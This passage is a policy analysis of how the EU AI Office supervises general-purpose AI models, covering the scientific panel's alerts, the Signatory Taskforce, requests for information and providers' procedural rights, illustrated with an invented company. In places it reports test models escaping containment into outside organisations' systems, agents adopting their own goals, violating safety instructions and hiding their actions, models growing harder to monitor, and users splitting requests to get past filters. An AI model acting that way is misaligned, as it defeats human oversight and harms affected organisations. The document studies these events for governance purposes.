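Suppose Larkfield, the invented signatory, still has a biological tier that reads "significant help to malicious actors". In September 2027, three months after it releases L1, two panel members learn of a university trial in which novices completed laboratory tasks three times as often with L1 as with the internet alone. The novices used the version that Larkfield sells throughout the EU, with its safeguards on.

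This should qualify. The alert can name the model, the danger and the evidence, and add that Larkfield's undefined tier doesn't show whether L1 needs stronger protections. If 34 members vote for it and the panel sends it on 4 October, the AI Office must decide by 18 October. If the Office asks for the trial's raw data on 11 October and the panel supplies it on 25 October, the deadline moves to 8 November.

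If the AI Office then evaluated L1 and confirmed the result, the Commission could request better safeguards and a defined tier that triggers them. In this case, an alert about a model could lead to a better framework.

If Larkfield's tier for harmful manipulation were equally vague, but nobody had evidence that L1 is unusually good at manipulating people, an alert would describe a gap in a document rather than a risk from L1. The AI Office could close the alert even if all 60 panel members had voted for it.

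A panel member might object that L1 is risky because Larkfield can't tell how dangerous it is. That is a good reason to test L1, but it doesn't fit the words "concrete identifiable risk" very well. The phrase "reason to suspect" means that the panel doesn't need proof, but the panel still has to suspect a specific risk.

The second ground doesn't help with vague frameworks either. L1 already counts as a model with systemic risk, so the AI Office would learn nothing new from an alert on this ground. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, such alerts are meant to identify models that may belong in that class. They would be useful if, for example, panel members suspected that a company had trained a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations and reported only half as many. The Commission could then bring the model under Article 55.

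The security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are a harder case. The risk was concrete, since the companies' models had broken into outside organisations' systems, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the incidents raised questions about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. Virkkunen maintains that the Act covers models' "whole life cycle", according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Article 90 doesn't expressly require a model to be on the market, but an alert can't override the Act's general exemption for research and testing. The panel would have stronger grounds for an alert if the company later released the same model, because the panel could then cite the escape as evidence of what the model might do.

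If a framework is merely vague, the panel could use its advisory role instead of issuing an alert. It could recommend how to make a risk tier for harmful manipulation measurable, and the secretariat would have to publish the recommendation, except for any confidential or strategically sensitive information. The panel wouldn't need evidence against a particular company, and the AI Office could use the recommendation in guidance for all signatories.

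### What the panel has done so far

The panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October 2026. The members discussed incidents in which companies lost control of models, whether people can still monitor how models reason and behave, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems.

Since then, the panel has suggested some of the questions in the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission doesn't say which questions came from the panel. One subject of the requests was how the companies had changed their risk assessment after the incidents, which is directly relevant to whether their frameworks are adequate.

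On 18 November, Ó hÉigeartaigh told the member states' representatives about the panel's role, as the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports. Five days later, the panel met in person for the first time, in Brussels. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions and the priorities on which it wants scientific advice, and invited members to suggest topics of their own. The members then discussed the scope of their first work in five areas:

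- evaluations;
- cyber risk;
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control.

These areas include all four risks that the Code requires every signatory to address. The panel could therefore help the AI Office decide what a good tier for each risk looks like, although the Commission doesn't mention frameworks or tiers as a topic. Nearly six months after its appointment, the panel was still deciding what its work should cover.

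The panel has probably not issued an alert. The Commission doesn't mention one on its page about the panel or in its account of the November meeting, where an alert would have been the most important news. The panel could still have issued one confidentially, because the 2025 regulation doesn't expressly require the Commission to publish alerts.

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic also suggest that the panel can influence an investigation without an alert. When the AI Office already wants to act, members can suggest questions. An alert would be more useful if the Office were slow or reluctant to act.

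### How much pressure an alert creates

The AI Office can close an alert without doing anything about the model. According to Recital 163, alerts will "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The regulation doesn't expressly require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, although it does require reasons for refusing a request for information.

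Even so, the Commission would be uncomfortable ignoring a warning from at least 31 experts it had chosen. If the model later caused serious harm, members of the European Parliament would ask why the Office had closed the alert. This pressure is weaker if the alert stays secret. The Office has to inform the AI Board before it acts on an alert, but the regulation doesn't require it to do so before closing one.

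The panel's members also have limited time. Most work in universities, and the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office requests, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative can claim travel costs but no fee. They would have to gather evidence about a company's model, persuade 30 or so colleagues and answer the Office's questions alongside their regular jobs. They are most likely to make that effort when a danger is obvious, and by then the AI Office may already know about it.

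## How did supervision work in the year before enforcement?

From 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026, the AI Act's duties applied to model developers, but the Commission couldn't compel answers or impose fines. If the AI Office found a framework too vague, it could only try to persuade the company to revise the framework. It did this in private talks with individual companies and, from January 2026, in meetings with signatories as a group. The topics of some group meetings are public, but the Commission appears to have published no comments on any company's framework.

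### What the Commission promised signatories

The European Commission set out its approach in a Q&A for companies considering signing the Code. If a signatory didn't fully implement every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would consider it to be acting in good faith and would be "ready to collaborate" to help it adhere to the Code. The Commission explained that it had published the Code only recently.

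The promise applied to commitments under the Code and didn't suspend the duties in Article 55. The Commission's only example was the Code's cybersecurity measures. A company may well need months to protect a model against theft, but defining a risk tier clearly should take much less time, so a signatory that still had an undefined tier in the summer of 2026 would have had a weak claim to more patience.

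The AI Office relied mainly on technical compliance dialogues with individual companies. The European Commission later said that "in one important way, nothing changes in August" 2026, because the dialogues would continue and perhaps intensify.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, describes supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative". Mätzler saw the AI Office's approach firsthand, so the description is good evidence of its tone. It is weaker evidence of results, because a cooperative official might press a company hard to rewrite its framework or accept whatever the company sends.

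### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which is meant to help companies apply the Code consistently. Its members included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft when it first met on 30 January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*). Membership is optional, but most signatories joined (Werner, 2026, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*).

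Taskforce members exchange views on how to apply the Code, discuss new research and may comment on draft guidance. The Office can use the meetings to tell them what it expects. It has to call only one meeting a year, but the taskforce held four in its first six months.

This arrangement lets the Office explain a requirement to many companies at once instead of negotiating an interpretation with each. But it also gives the companies under supervision a regular opportunity to influence how the Office reads the rules. The taskforce may gather outside views, and any formal public consultation on guidance still goes ahead. However, the Office publishes only high-level summaries of the meetings, subject to commercial confidentiality, so outsiders can't easily tell who argued for what.

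### Forecasts and harmful manipulation

In March 2026 the taskforce discussed harmful manipulation and forecasts of when a company's models will reach higher risk tiers. The Code requires every framework to include these forecasts. The discussion suggests that the AI Office treats them as a real part of risk management, since it would have little need to discuss them with signatories if it only wanted to check that a framework contained a date.

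Officials can also use a forecast to check indirectly whether a tier is measurable. Suppose Larkfield, the invented signatory, predicts that its models will give "significant help to malicious actors" in 2028. An official who asks what Larkfield expects to observe that year will find that the tier has no test for whether a model has reached it. Tier definitions also complicate comparisons between companies' forecasts. If Larkfield expects to reach its next cyber tier in 2027 and a competitor expects to reach its own in 2030, they may disagree about the pace of progress, or they may have set their tiers at different capability levels.

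Such forecasts soon proved difficult. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told members of the European Parliament in May that the model's cyber capabilities were a major advance and that other models would soon follow (LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). A company that had extrapolated linearly from its earlier results could easily have predicted too late a date for reaching the next tier. The Office can compare each signatory's earlier forecast with its models' current capabilities, and ask for a larger safety margin if progress was much faster than forecast.

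It isn't clear how much the March discussion changed. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* about two months later, and the public text still lacked both a forecast and tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI may have included both in the confidential version. If it didn't, the meeting had little effect on one of the most important signatories.

### Monitoring after release and competitors' risks

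The taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered monitoring after release, "marginal-risk" clauses and the transparency of web crawlers, which is a copyright matter.

The AI Office explained how companies can monitor and analyse real-world use of a model to assess systemic risks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. For example, Larkfield might find that users get around L1's filters by splitting a dangerous request into ten harmless-looking ones, a tactic that its pre-release tests had missed.

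The Office said such information can complement pre-release evaluations. This does little to help OpenAI justify a public framework that, for harmful manipulation, favours monitoring over tiers.

A marginal-risk clause lets a company change its approach to safety when a competitor releases a capable but potentially unsafe model. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office stressed that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

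The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard achieves less once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose Larkfield limits its best cyber model to vetted customers, and a competitor then offers an equally capable model to everyone. Larkfield could argue that opening up its model would add only 5% to the total harm. It might be right, but ten companies that each acted on this argument would together add 50%. The competitor might also withdraw its model a month later, after Larkfield had dropped its limits.

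OpenAI and Anthropic already attach conditions to provisions of this kind. For example, OpenAI promises to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, and Anthropic requires board approval. The Office might have safeguards like these in mind, but neither of CADE's summaries defines "exceptional" or "appropriate".

The July discussion is the clearest public example from that year of the AI Office taking a position on what a framework may contain. The position is fairly lenient, since the Office could have argued that competitors' behaviour is irrelevant under Measure 4.1. The Office accepted the clauses in exceptional cases, so it will have to decide which cases qualify, which is difficult. It could make this easier by asking companies to define those cases in their frameworks, before a competitor's release puts them under pressure.

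### The talks about Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented exchange with a single company was with Anthropic, about a model it hadn't released in the EU. On 17 April 2026 the Commission confirmed that it was talking to the company about its models, including those for cybersecurity. Landauro (2026) reports in *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed to Anthropic's signature of the Code. Regnier said this obliged the company to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe".

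Regnier's reading fits the Code, which requires frameworks to take account of unreleased models too. That reading gave the Commission a reason to ask Anthropic about Mythos, but no way to obtain the model.

On 6 May, Sioli told a parliamentary committee that the talks hadn't led to access to Mythos. She hoped Anthropic would take all the precautions in the Code before releasing the model to the public. Members at the same debate warned that the EU's rules were inadequate for such models, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Anthropic had declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because it came at short notice.

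OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access that month to a new model that could find and exploit security flaws. The offer counts in favour of informal contacts, although LaCasse suggests that Anthropic's competitors were positioning themselves as alternatives. Because OpenAI volunteered access, the offer shows that the company was willing to cooperate, not that the Commission could have insisted on it.

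Commission officials planned to meet Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May to learn more about Mythos and request access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). By 1 June, Anthropic had decided to let ENISA test the model, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The Commission spoke of "several productive meetings" (Reuters, 2026).

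A US export order soon disrupted the agreement and had cut ENISA off by 19 June, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA was finally testing a later version, Mythos 5, in September, AFP reported in *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

Anthropic also chose to give access to ENISA rather than the AI Office. ENISA supports the Commission's digital department, so its findings may reach the officials who assess Anthropic's framework. But ENISA focuses mainly on defending European networks. To judge the framework, the AI Office would need to know whether Mythos had reached one of Anthropic's risk tiers and whether the planned safeguards were in place. Searching European software for flaws might not establish either.

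### What happened to the frameworks

The AI Office probably had several frameworks to read well before it could enforce anything. Under the Code's deadlines, a signatory that notified the Commission of a model on 16 August 2025 had to submit its framework by 19 September, which would have left the Office more than ten months to read and discuss it. But a company relying on the good-faith promise may have taken longer. The Commission doesn't appear to have published who submitted a framework or when.

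Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all published new frameworks during the year. The timing is consistent with pressure from the AI Office, but California's law on frontier AI, which all three companies cite, may explain it at least as well.

OpenAI's announcements don't mention any comments from the AI Office. The closest they come is a promise on 31 July 2026 to keep "learning from regulators and the broader ecosystem", which could refer to detailed criticism of its risk tiers or to almost no feedback.

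The published documents only partly show whether the talks worked. If the AI Office had persuaded companies to define their tiers more clearly by mid-2026, most of the improvements were only in the companies' confidential versions.

### Was the quiet approach justified?

The AI Office had little choice but to start with cooperation. A public dispute would have exposed its lack of powers, and a signatory that disliked the criticism could have withdrawn from the Code. Private talks can also produce a better risk tier in weeks, whereas the Commission's cases against Temu and AliExpress took years. The group meetings also gave members some warning of the Office's views, so a company whose staff heard the July discussion can't easily claim surprise if the Office later objects to a broad marginal-risk clause.

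The approach worked much less well when the Office needed something a company didn't want to share. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to access several advanced models, including Mythos. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

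Before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, think tanks, members of the Parliament and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter urging the Office to use them as soon as concerns arose. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, argued that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years" (Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). She wanted the Office to concentrate its small staff on the few companies with the most capable models.

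The Office also deserves criticism for keeping the talks secret. It could have helped every signatory, without revealing trade secrets, by publishing anonymous examples of common weaknesses, such as risk tiers that lack a test.

Secrecy could also cause trouble in a later case. Larkfield might claim that officials read its framework in 2025, discussed it several times and never objected to "significant help". The Office could reply that it had promised patience, not approval, but this would be far more convincing if it had put its objections in writing at the time.

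## What have the first formal requests for information shown?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began. More than 30 companies received requests that month, and the Office later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from their test environments. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. But the Commission doesn't appear to have published a finding on whether any company's framework is adequate. The questions it has made public are mostly about security and incidents, not about how companies define their risk tiers.

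### The requests of August 2026

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, the lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Under EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a "simple request", but not for leaving it unanswered. Article 101 of the AI Act, however, allows a fine for ignoring any request under Article 91.

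Mätzler takes the letters as a sign that the AI Office expects companies to have used the previous year to check whether their models pose systemic risk, write their documentation, appoint a representative in the EU, and either sign the Code or find another way to comply with what its three chapters cover. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

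The best-supported figure for the number of recipients is "more than 30". A Commission spokesman gave it in August and said the companies were in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission repeated the figure on 1 September but didn't name the companies, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, an AFP story in The Star (2026).

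Reports differ on whether all of these companies had to answer questions about safety. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, says the Commission asked more than 30 companies about safety and security in late August, and about transparency and copyright later. But Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which retells a Euractiv interview with Virkkunen, says only selected developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions, while more than 30 companies received a separate set about copyright.

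Mätzler's account explains most of the difference. Both reports could be partly right if the Office sent a basic request to many providers and added questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. The Code's drafters expected few such providers, so most of the 30 or more companies probably didn't have to answer questions about Article 55. The Commission doesn't appear to have published how many did.

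(The Reuters story also mentions fines of up to 7% of turnover. That is the AI Act's maximum for prohibited uses of AI, not for model providers.)

According to Nemko Digital, the safety questions covered:

- cybersecurity and physical protection, including measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model;
- the access that outside evaluators get, and what the company does with their safety recommendations;
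- how the company monitors the use of its models after release.

On 9 October, Virkkunen added that the security questions include whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The answers should help the Office check whether companies do what their frameworks describe. If Larkfield, the invented signatory, wrote in its framework that it acts on outside evaluators' recommendations, the Office can now ask for examples. None of the reported topics covers risk tiers or the criteria for accepting a risk, though the Office may have raised these in its unpublished questions on Article 55. It also had less need to ask about these topics with signatories, who must already have given it their full frameworks.

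The requests are more useful to the Office when sent to companies that haven't signed the Code, because it has no automatic right to receive a framework from them. Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had also sent requests to Chinese companies. She didn't name them, but neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has signed, so a formal request may be the Office's best way to find out how such companies assess risk.

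Some leading developers may not have received the August safety questions. Virkkunen said the Commission hadn't asked every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, and none had replied when it published.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had entered Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had entered the systems of three outside organisations.

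The Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies on 31 July, two days before its new powers began, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In early September it confirmed that it had been in contact with them about their models' cybersecurity risks. But it wouldn't say whether they had received any of the August requests, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered by the European Commission's first inspections*.

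Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic in an October interview, summarised in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews reported two days later that the AI Office had sent the companies requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

That judgement concerned the evidence the companies had provided, not whether they had broken the law. The reports don't explain what was missing. A company's own account of an incident may describe what went wrong and how the company fixed it, but leave out similar cases that caused no visible damage.

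The Office did ask about such cases. The European Commission says that it asked the companies:

- about all instances in which their models had breached containment;
- whether the EU was affected;
- what they had changed in their risk assessment, and in their safety and security practices, as a result.

The Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk's summary of a Rapporteur article. The article describes a request for "additional information", so the Office has probably questioned the two companies at least twice.

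The question about all instances matters because outsiders mostly know about incidents companies choose to disclose. Members of the EU's scientific panel, which contributed some of the questions, told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews. They also warned that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices.

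The questions about risk assessment and monitoring come closest to testing a framework. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, helps explain why. The UN General Assembly set up this panel, which is separate from the EU's. The panel concluded that the immediate lesson of the OpenAI incident was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they do.

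These explanations call for different changes. If the problem was poor cybersecurity, a company can isolate its test environment better. If the model also tended to pursue goals nobody gave it, isolation would not remove that tendency, and the company needs better tests and tiers for loss of control. If a company's reply lists only security fixes, the AI Office should ask why the company thinks its risk assessment was right.

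Borak notes that Meta's models were also involved in hacking incidents, but the reports name only OpenAI and Anthropic as having received the questions about containment.

### The position in early December

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. It could open them that month, though the decision might slip to January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information, for which we are currently assessing the replies". As of 6 December, there were no reports that the Commission had opened proceedings.

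The two accounts are compatible, because officials can prepare a case while still reading the replies. Opening proceedings wouldn't mean the Commission had found a breach.

Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would be a more natural basis for a case than Article 55's cybersecurity duty, which requires a company to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A company could argue that this duty doesn't extend to protecting others from the model. A case about risk assessment would also bring the Commission closer to reviewing a framework, since the framework sets out how a company assesses risk.

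In their open letter to the European Council, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called on the Commission to follow up its requests with the AI Act's stronger powers, including model evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

### Does the AI Act cover models that are still being tested?

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. According to Euronews, both incidents happened during testing, before the models reached the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity".

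The Act's definitions support Scannell. A company places a model on the market by first supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for first use, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose. Losing control of a model fits neither definition. Scannell thinks it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service.

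The Commission has several arguments on the other side:

- **The wording of Article 55.** The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks expressly includes risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its release or use.
- **The notification duty.** A company may have to notify the Commission of a model under Article 52 before training ends, so the Act already imposes at least one duty during development.
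- **The recitals.** Recital 110 says that systemic risks can arise along the entire lifecycle of a model. Recital 115 expects a provider to report a serious incident that "the development or use of the model" causes.

The companies can answer each of these arguments. On their reading, the word "development" still has a purpose, because by the time a company releases a model, it must have assessed any dangers that training created, such as a hidden tendency to deceive users. An express duty to notify early doesn't imply that all the other duties start early. And recitals can't override Article 2(8), although recital 115 is awkward for the companies because it specifically mentions incidents that development causes.

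A Commission official gave Euronews a narrower interpretation, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase." On this view, the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Euronews reported that the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why the public might want the Act to apply, but it doesn't fit the text very well. Article 2(8) depends on what the company was doing and whether it had already released the model, not on who suffered the consequences. An effect in the EU could help show that European law applies to an American company, but not that the company was doing something other than testing.

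The official's theory has some support in the last sentence of Article 2(8), which excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. A model that enters a real company's network is no longer in a simulated environment. But an accidental escape is a poor match for the Act's definition of such testing, which is temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act.

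The official's theory is also narrower than the one Bloomberg's sources described. If the Commission won't enforce the Act during the testing phase, it can't easily fine a company for assessing risks badly during internal research. To do so, it would have to explain why an escape makes the earlier assessment subject to the Act.

The Code is much clearer about development. It requires a company's framework to take account of models still in development, and bars the company from continuing development if the risks are unacceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to this when they signed. Larkfield could hardly claim that its framework was irrelevant to a model it was testing. However, the Code is voluntary and can't extend the AI Act to activities that the Act excludes.

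The companies therefore have the stronger argument about the escapes themselves, as long as the models weren't yet on the market. Article 2(8) doesn't cover tests a company runs after it starts selling a model, and some kinds of internal use also count as placing a model on the market.

The Commission would have a stronger case if it focused on what the companies did next. Suppose Larkfield learns in July that a model has escaped from a test, then releases that model in September without changing its risk assessment. The Commission could argue that Larkfield ignored strong evidence of a risk from a model that it then sold in the EU. It could use the escape as evidence without proving the escape was itself a breach. The question about what the companies have changed in their risk assessment is well suited to this kind of case.

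Neither company appears to have refused to answer. The requests therefore haven't tested whether a company could lawfully withhold information about a model it has never released.

### How an incident could expose a vague framework

Suppose Larkfield is testing a new model, L2, in October 2027 when it enters a supplier's network. Larkfield's framework defines its tier for loss of control as "the model shows a concerning degree of autonomy". The AI Office sends Larkfield the questions it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic.

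| Question | Larkfield's reply | What it tells the AI Office about the framework |
|---|---|---|
| How often have your models breached containment? | Three times since June | Whether repeated breaches led Larkfield to look more closely at the risk |
| Was the EU affected? | Yes, one supplier in France | Very little, though it matters for the dispute over scope |
| What did you change in your risk assessment? | Nothing, because L2 hasn't reached the tier | That an escape doesn't count as reaching the tier, or that nobody has defined what does |
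| What did you change in your security? | The test network is now fully separate | Whether the planned safeguards were too weak |
| Is L2 harder to monitor than earlier models? | Yes, in long tasks | Whether Larkfield can still rely on safeguards that depend on monitoring |

The reply about risk assessment is the most revealing. The tier has no test, so Larkfield can claim after any incident that L2 is still below it. The Office could then ask who decided this and which results they used. If Larkfield had defined the tier as "the model leaves its test environment without instructions at least once in 1,000 runs", the incident would have given it an obvious reason to rerun the test, and the Office could then check the result.

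The Code treats a serious incident or near miss as a reason to reassess a framework early if it indicates that a model's risks are probably unacceptable. Larkfield should therefore be able to produce a record of why it decided that L2's escape did not indicate this. It should have that record even if, as it might argue, L2 escaped because of a simple error in the network settings and the escape shows nothing about its capabilities. If Larkfield has no such record, the Office has learned something important about how the company uses its framework.

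Reviewing frameworks through requests about an incident is slow and uneven, because the requests mostly expose weaknesses related to that incident. Questions about containment wouldn't reveal that a company has no tier for harmful manipulation or hasn't defined its biological tier. A company with an equally vague framework but no known incidents might not face such questions.

The requests could also discourage openness. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their incidents publicly, and they are the only companies known to have received these detailed questions. Another company might decide to say as little as possible about a model that escapes during testing, especially if its lawyers think the AI Act doesn't require a report. The AI Office could reduce that incentive by asking every provider of a model with systemic risk how often its models have breached containment. In the same request,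 it could ask which test result would put a model in each risk tier.

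## What rights does a provider have, and how closely would the EU courts review a finding?

A company that faces a fine over its framework has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's case, and it can later ask the EU courts to annul the decision. Judges usually give the Commission some leeway on difficult technical questions, but they give it none on what the law requires, and they annul decisions whose reasons are incomplete. A finding that a framework is too vague would depend largely on what the law requires and on the reasons the Commission gives, so judges would probably review it more closely than a finding that a model is dangerous. No EU court appears to have ruled yet on the AI Act's duties for model providers, but cases about competition law and online platforms give a fairly good idea of what judges would look for.

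### The right to be heard

The AI Act's general rule on providers' rights is one sentence long. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that it simply borrows Article 18 of an older law on product safety checks, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), and applies it to model providers with the necessary changes. Under Article 18, an authority must:

- state the "exact grounds" for any measure, decision or order;
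- inform the company without delay, and explain how and by when it can challenge the measure;
- give the company at least 10 working days to respond beforehand, unless the matter is too urgent;
- hear the company as soon as possible afterwards if urgency prevented an earlier hearing, and promptly review the measure.

Suppose the Commission wants Larkfield, the invented signatory, to withhold its model L1 from new customers until it defines its biological tier of "significant help to malicious actors". Larkfield would normally have two working weeks to reply. The Commission would also have to explain what is wrong with the tier, because calling the framework "insufficiently detailed" would hardly count as giving exact grounds.

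Stricter rules apply when the Commission plans a fine and has sent the company preliminary findings under Article 101(2) of the AI Act. These rules are in the July 2026 implementing regulation, which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Larkfield must reply in writing by a deadline the Commission sets, which must allow at least 21 days. It can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The reply can't exceed 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. That is plenty of space to argue about the meaning of "significant help", but not enough to argue about the results of dozens of biological tests. The regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing, which companies can request in EU competition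 cases.

### Seeing the evidence

Larkfield can't see the Commission's file until it has received the preliminary findings. It then gets every document that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. Only a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file unredacted, and they can't tell Larkfield what it contains. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them. Neither Larkfield nor these outside advisers can see the internal papers of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel, though the Commission may disclose and use whatever it needs to prove a breach.

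These rules would matter if the Commission compared Larkfield's framework with those of its competitors. Larkfield's outside experts could check whether a competitor's biological tier was more precise. But the scientists who wrote Larkfield's own tier might see only a redacted version, and they may be the people best able to explain why the comparison is unfair. The experts have one week to request a version they can share with Larkfield, and the Commission may agree only if Larkfield couldn't properly defend itself without it.

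The five-year limit on fines protects Larkfield as well. If it corrected its tier on 30 September 2027, the Commission would normally have until the end of September 2032 to fine it for the earlier period, or until 2037 at the latest if investigative steps kept restarting the five years. Time spent on EU court review of a Commission decision doesn't count, which can extend that deadline. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

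### What industry wanted

The technology trade association CCIA Europe asked for several changes to these rules when the Commission consulted on its draft in April 2026. The Commission made a small concession on the time to reply and almost none on the other requests.

| Subject | CCIA Europe's request | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days, up from 14 in the draft |
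| Length of the answer | Exceptions to the 50-page limit | No exceptions |
| Objecting to the disclosure of secrets | Possible extensions of the one-week limit | One week |
| Restarting the five-year limit | A closed list of steps that restart it | Any investigative step restarts it |
| Ten-year maximum | An absolute limit | Time in court extends it |
| Interim measures | Remove them | Kept |

The European Commission briefly explains its choices in the regulation's recitals. It wanted replies to be written and succinct so that proceedings would be efficient and still respect the right to be heard. It chose the rules on file access to balance a company's right to defend itself with the protection of other people's secrets, and it set limitation periods to provide legal certainty.

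CCIA Europe's request for more time is reasonable, since a company may have to answer a technical case that the Commission has spent a year preparing. Its position on access to the file is harder to assess because its members have conflicting interests. A company under investigation wants to see as much of the file as possible, while a competitor whose source code is in it wants to limit access. CCIA Europe mostly took the competitor's side and called the access proposed in the draft "overly broad".

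### Keeping a model off the market before a case opens

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and if it has made a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that a breach looks likely at first sight. The measures can include preventing a company from making a model available at all. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reported that the clause was already in the draft.

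The Commission would need evidence that L1 could soon cause serious damage, such as a trial in which it helped novices make a dangerous virus. A vague framework alone wouldn't be enough. The Commission would also struggle to use the power before a first launch, because it must point to a breach of the AI Act, and the Act mostly exempts development work before release.

It is doubtful that the Commission could lawfully give itself this power. An implementing act sets out how to apply a law, and it can't add important powers that the legislators left out. The AI Act authorises two relevant kinds of implementing act. Article 92(6) covers "the detailed arrangements and the conditions for the evaluations" of models, not bans on them. Article 101(6) covers arrangements and "procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. A sales ban does not safeguard the company, and one ordered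 before those proceedings is hard to describe as an arrangement for them.

CCIA Europe made the same basic objection, arguing that EU legislators had granted such powers only for AI systems. Other EU laws support its view, since the Digital Services Act and the main regulation on competition procedure themselves give the Commission the power to order interim measures. The recitals of the implementing regulation don't explain where the equivalent power comes from.

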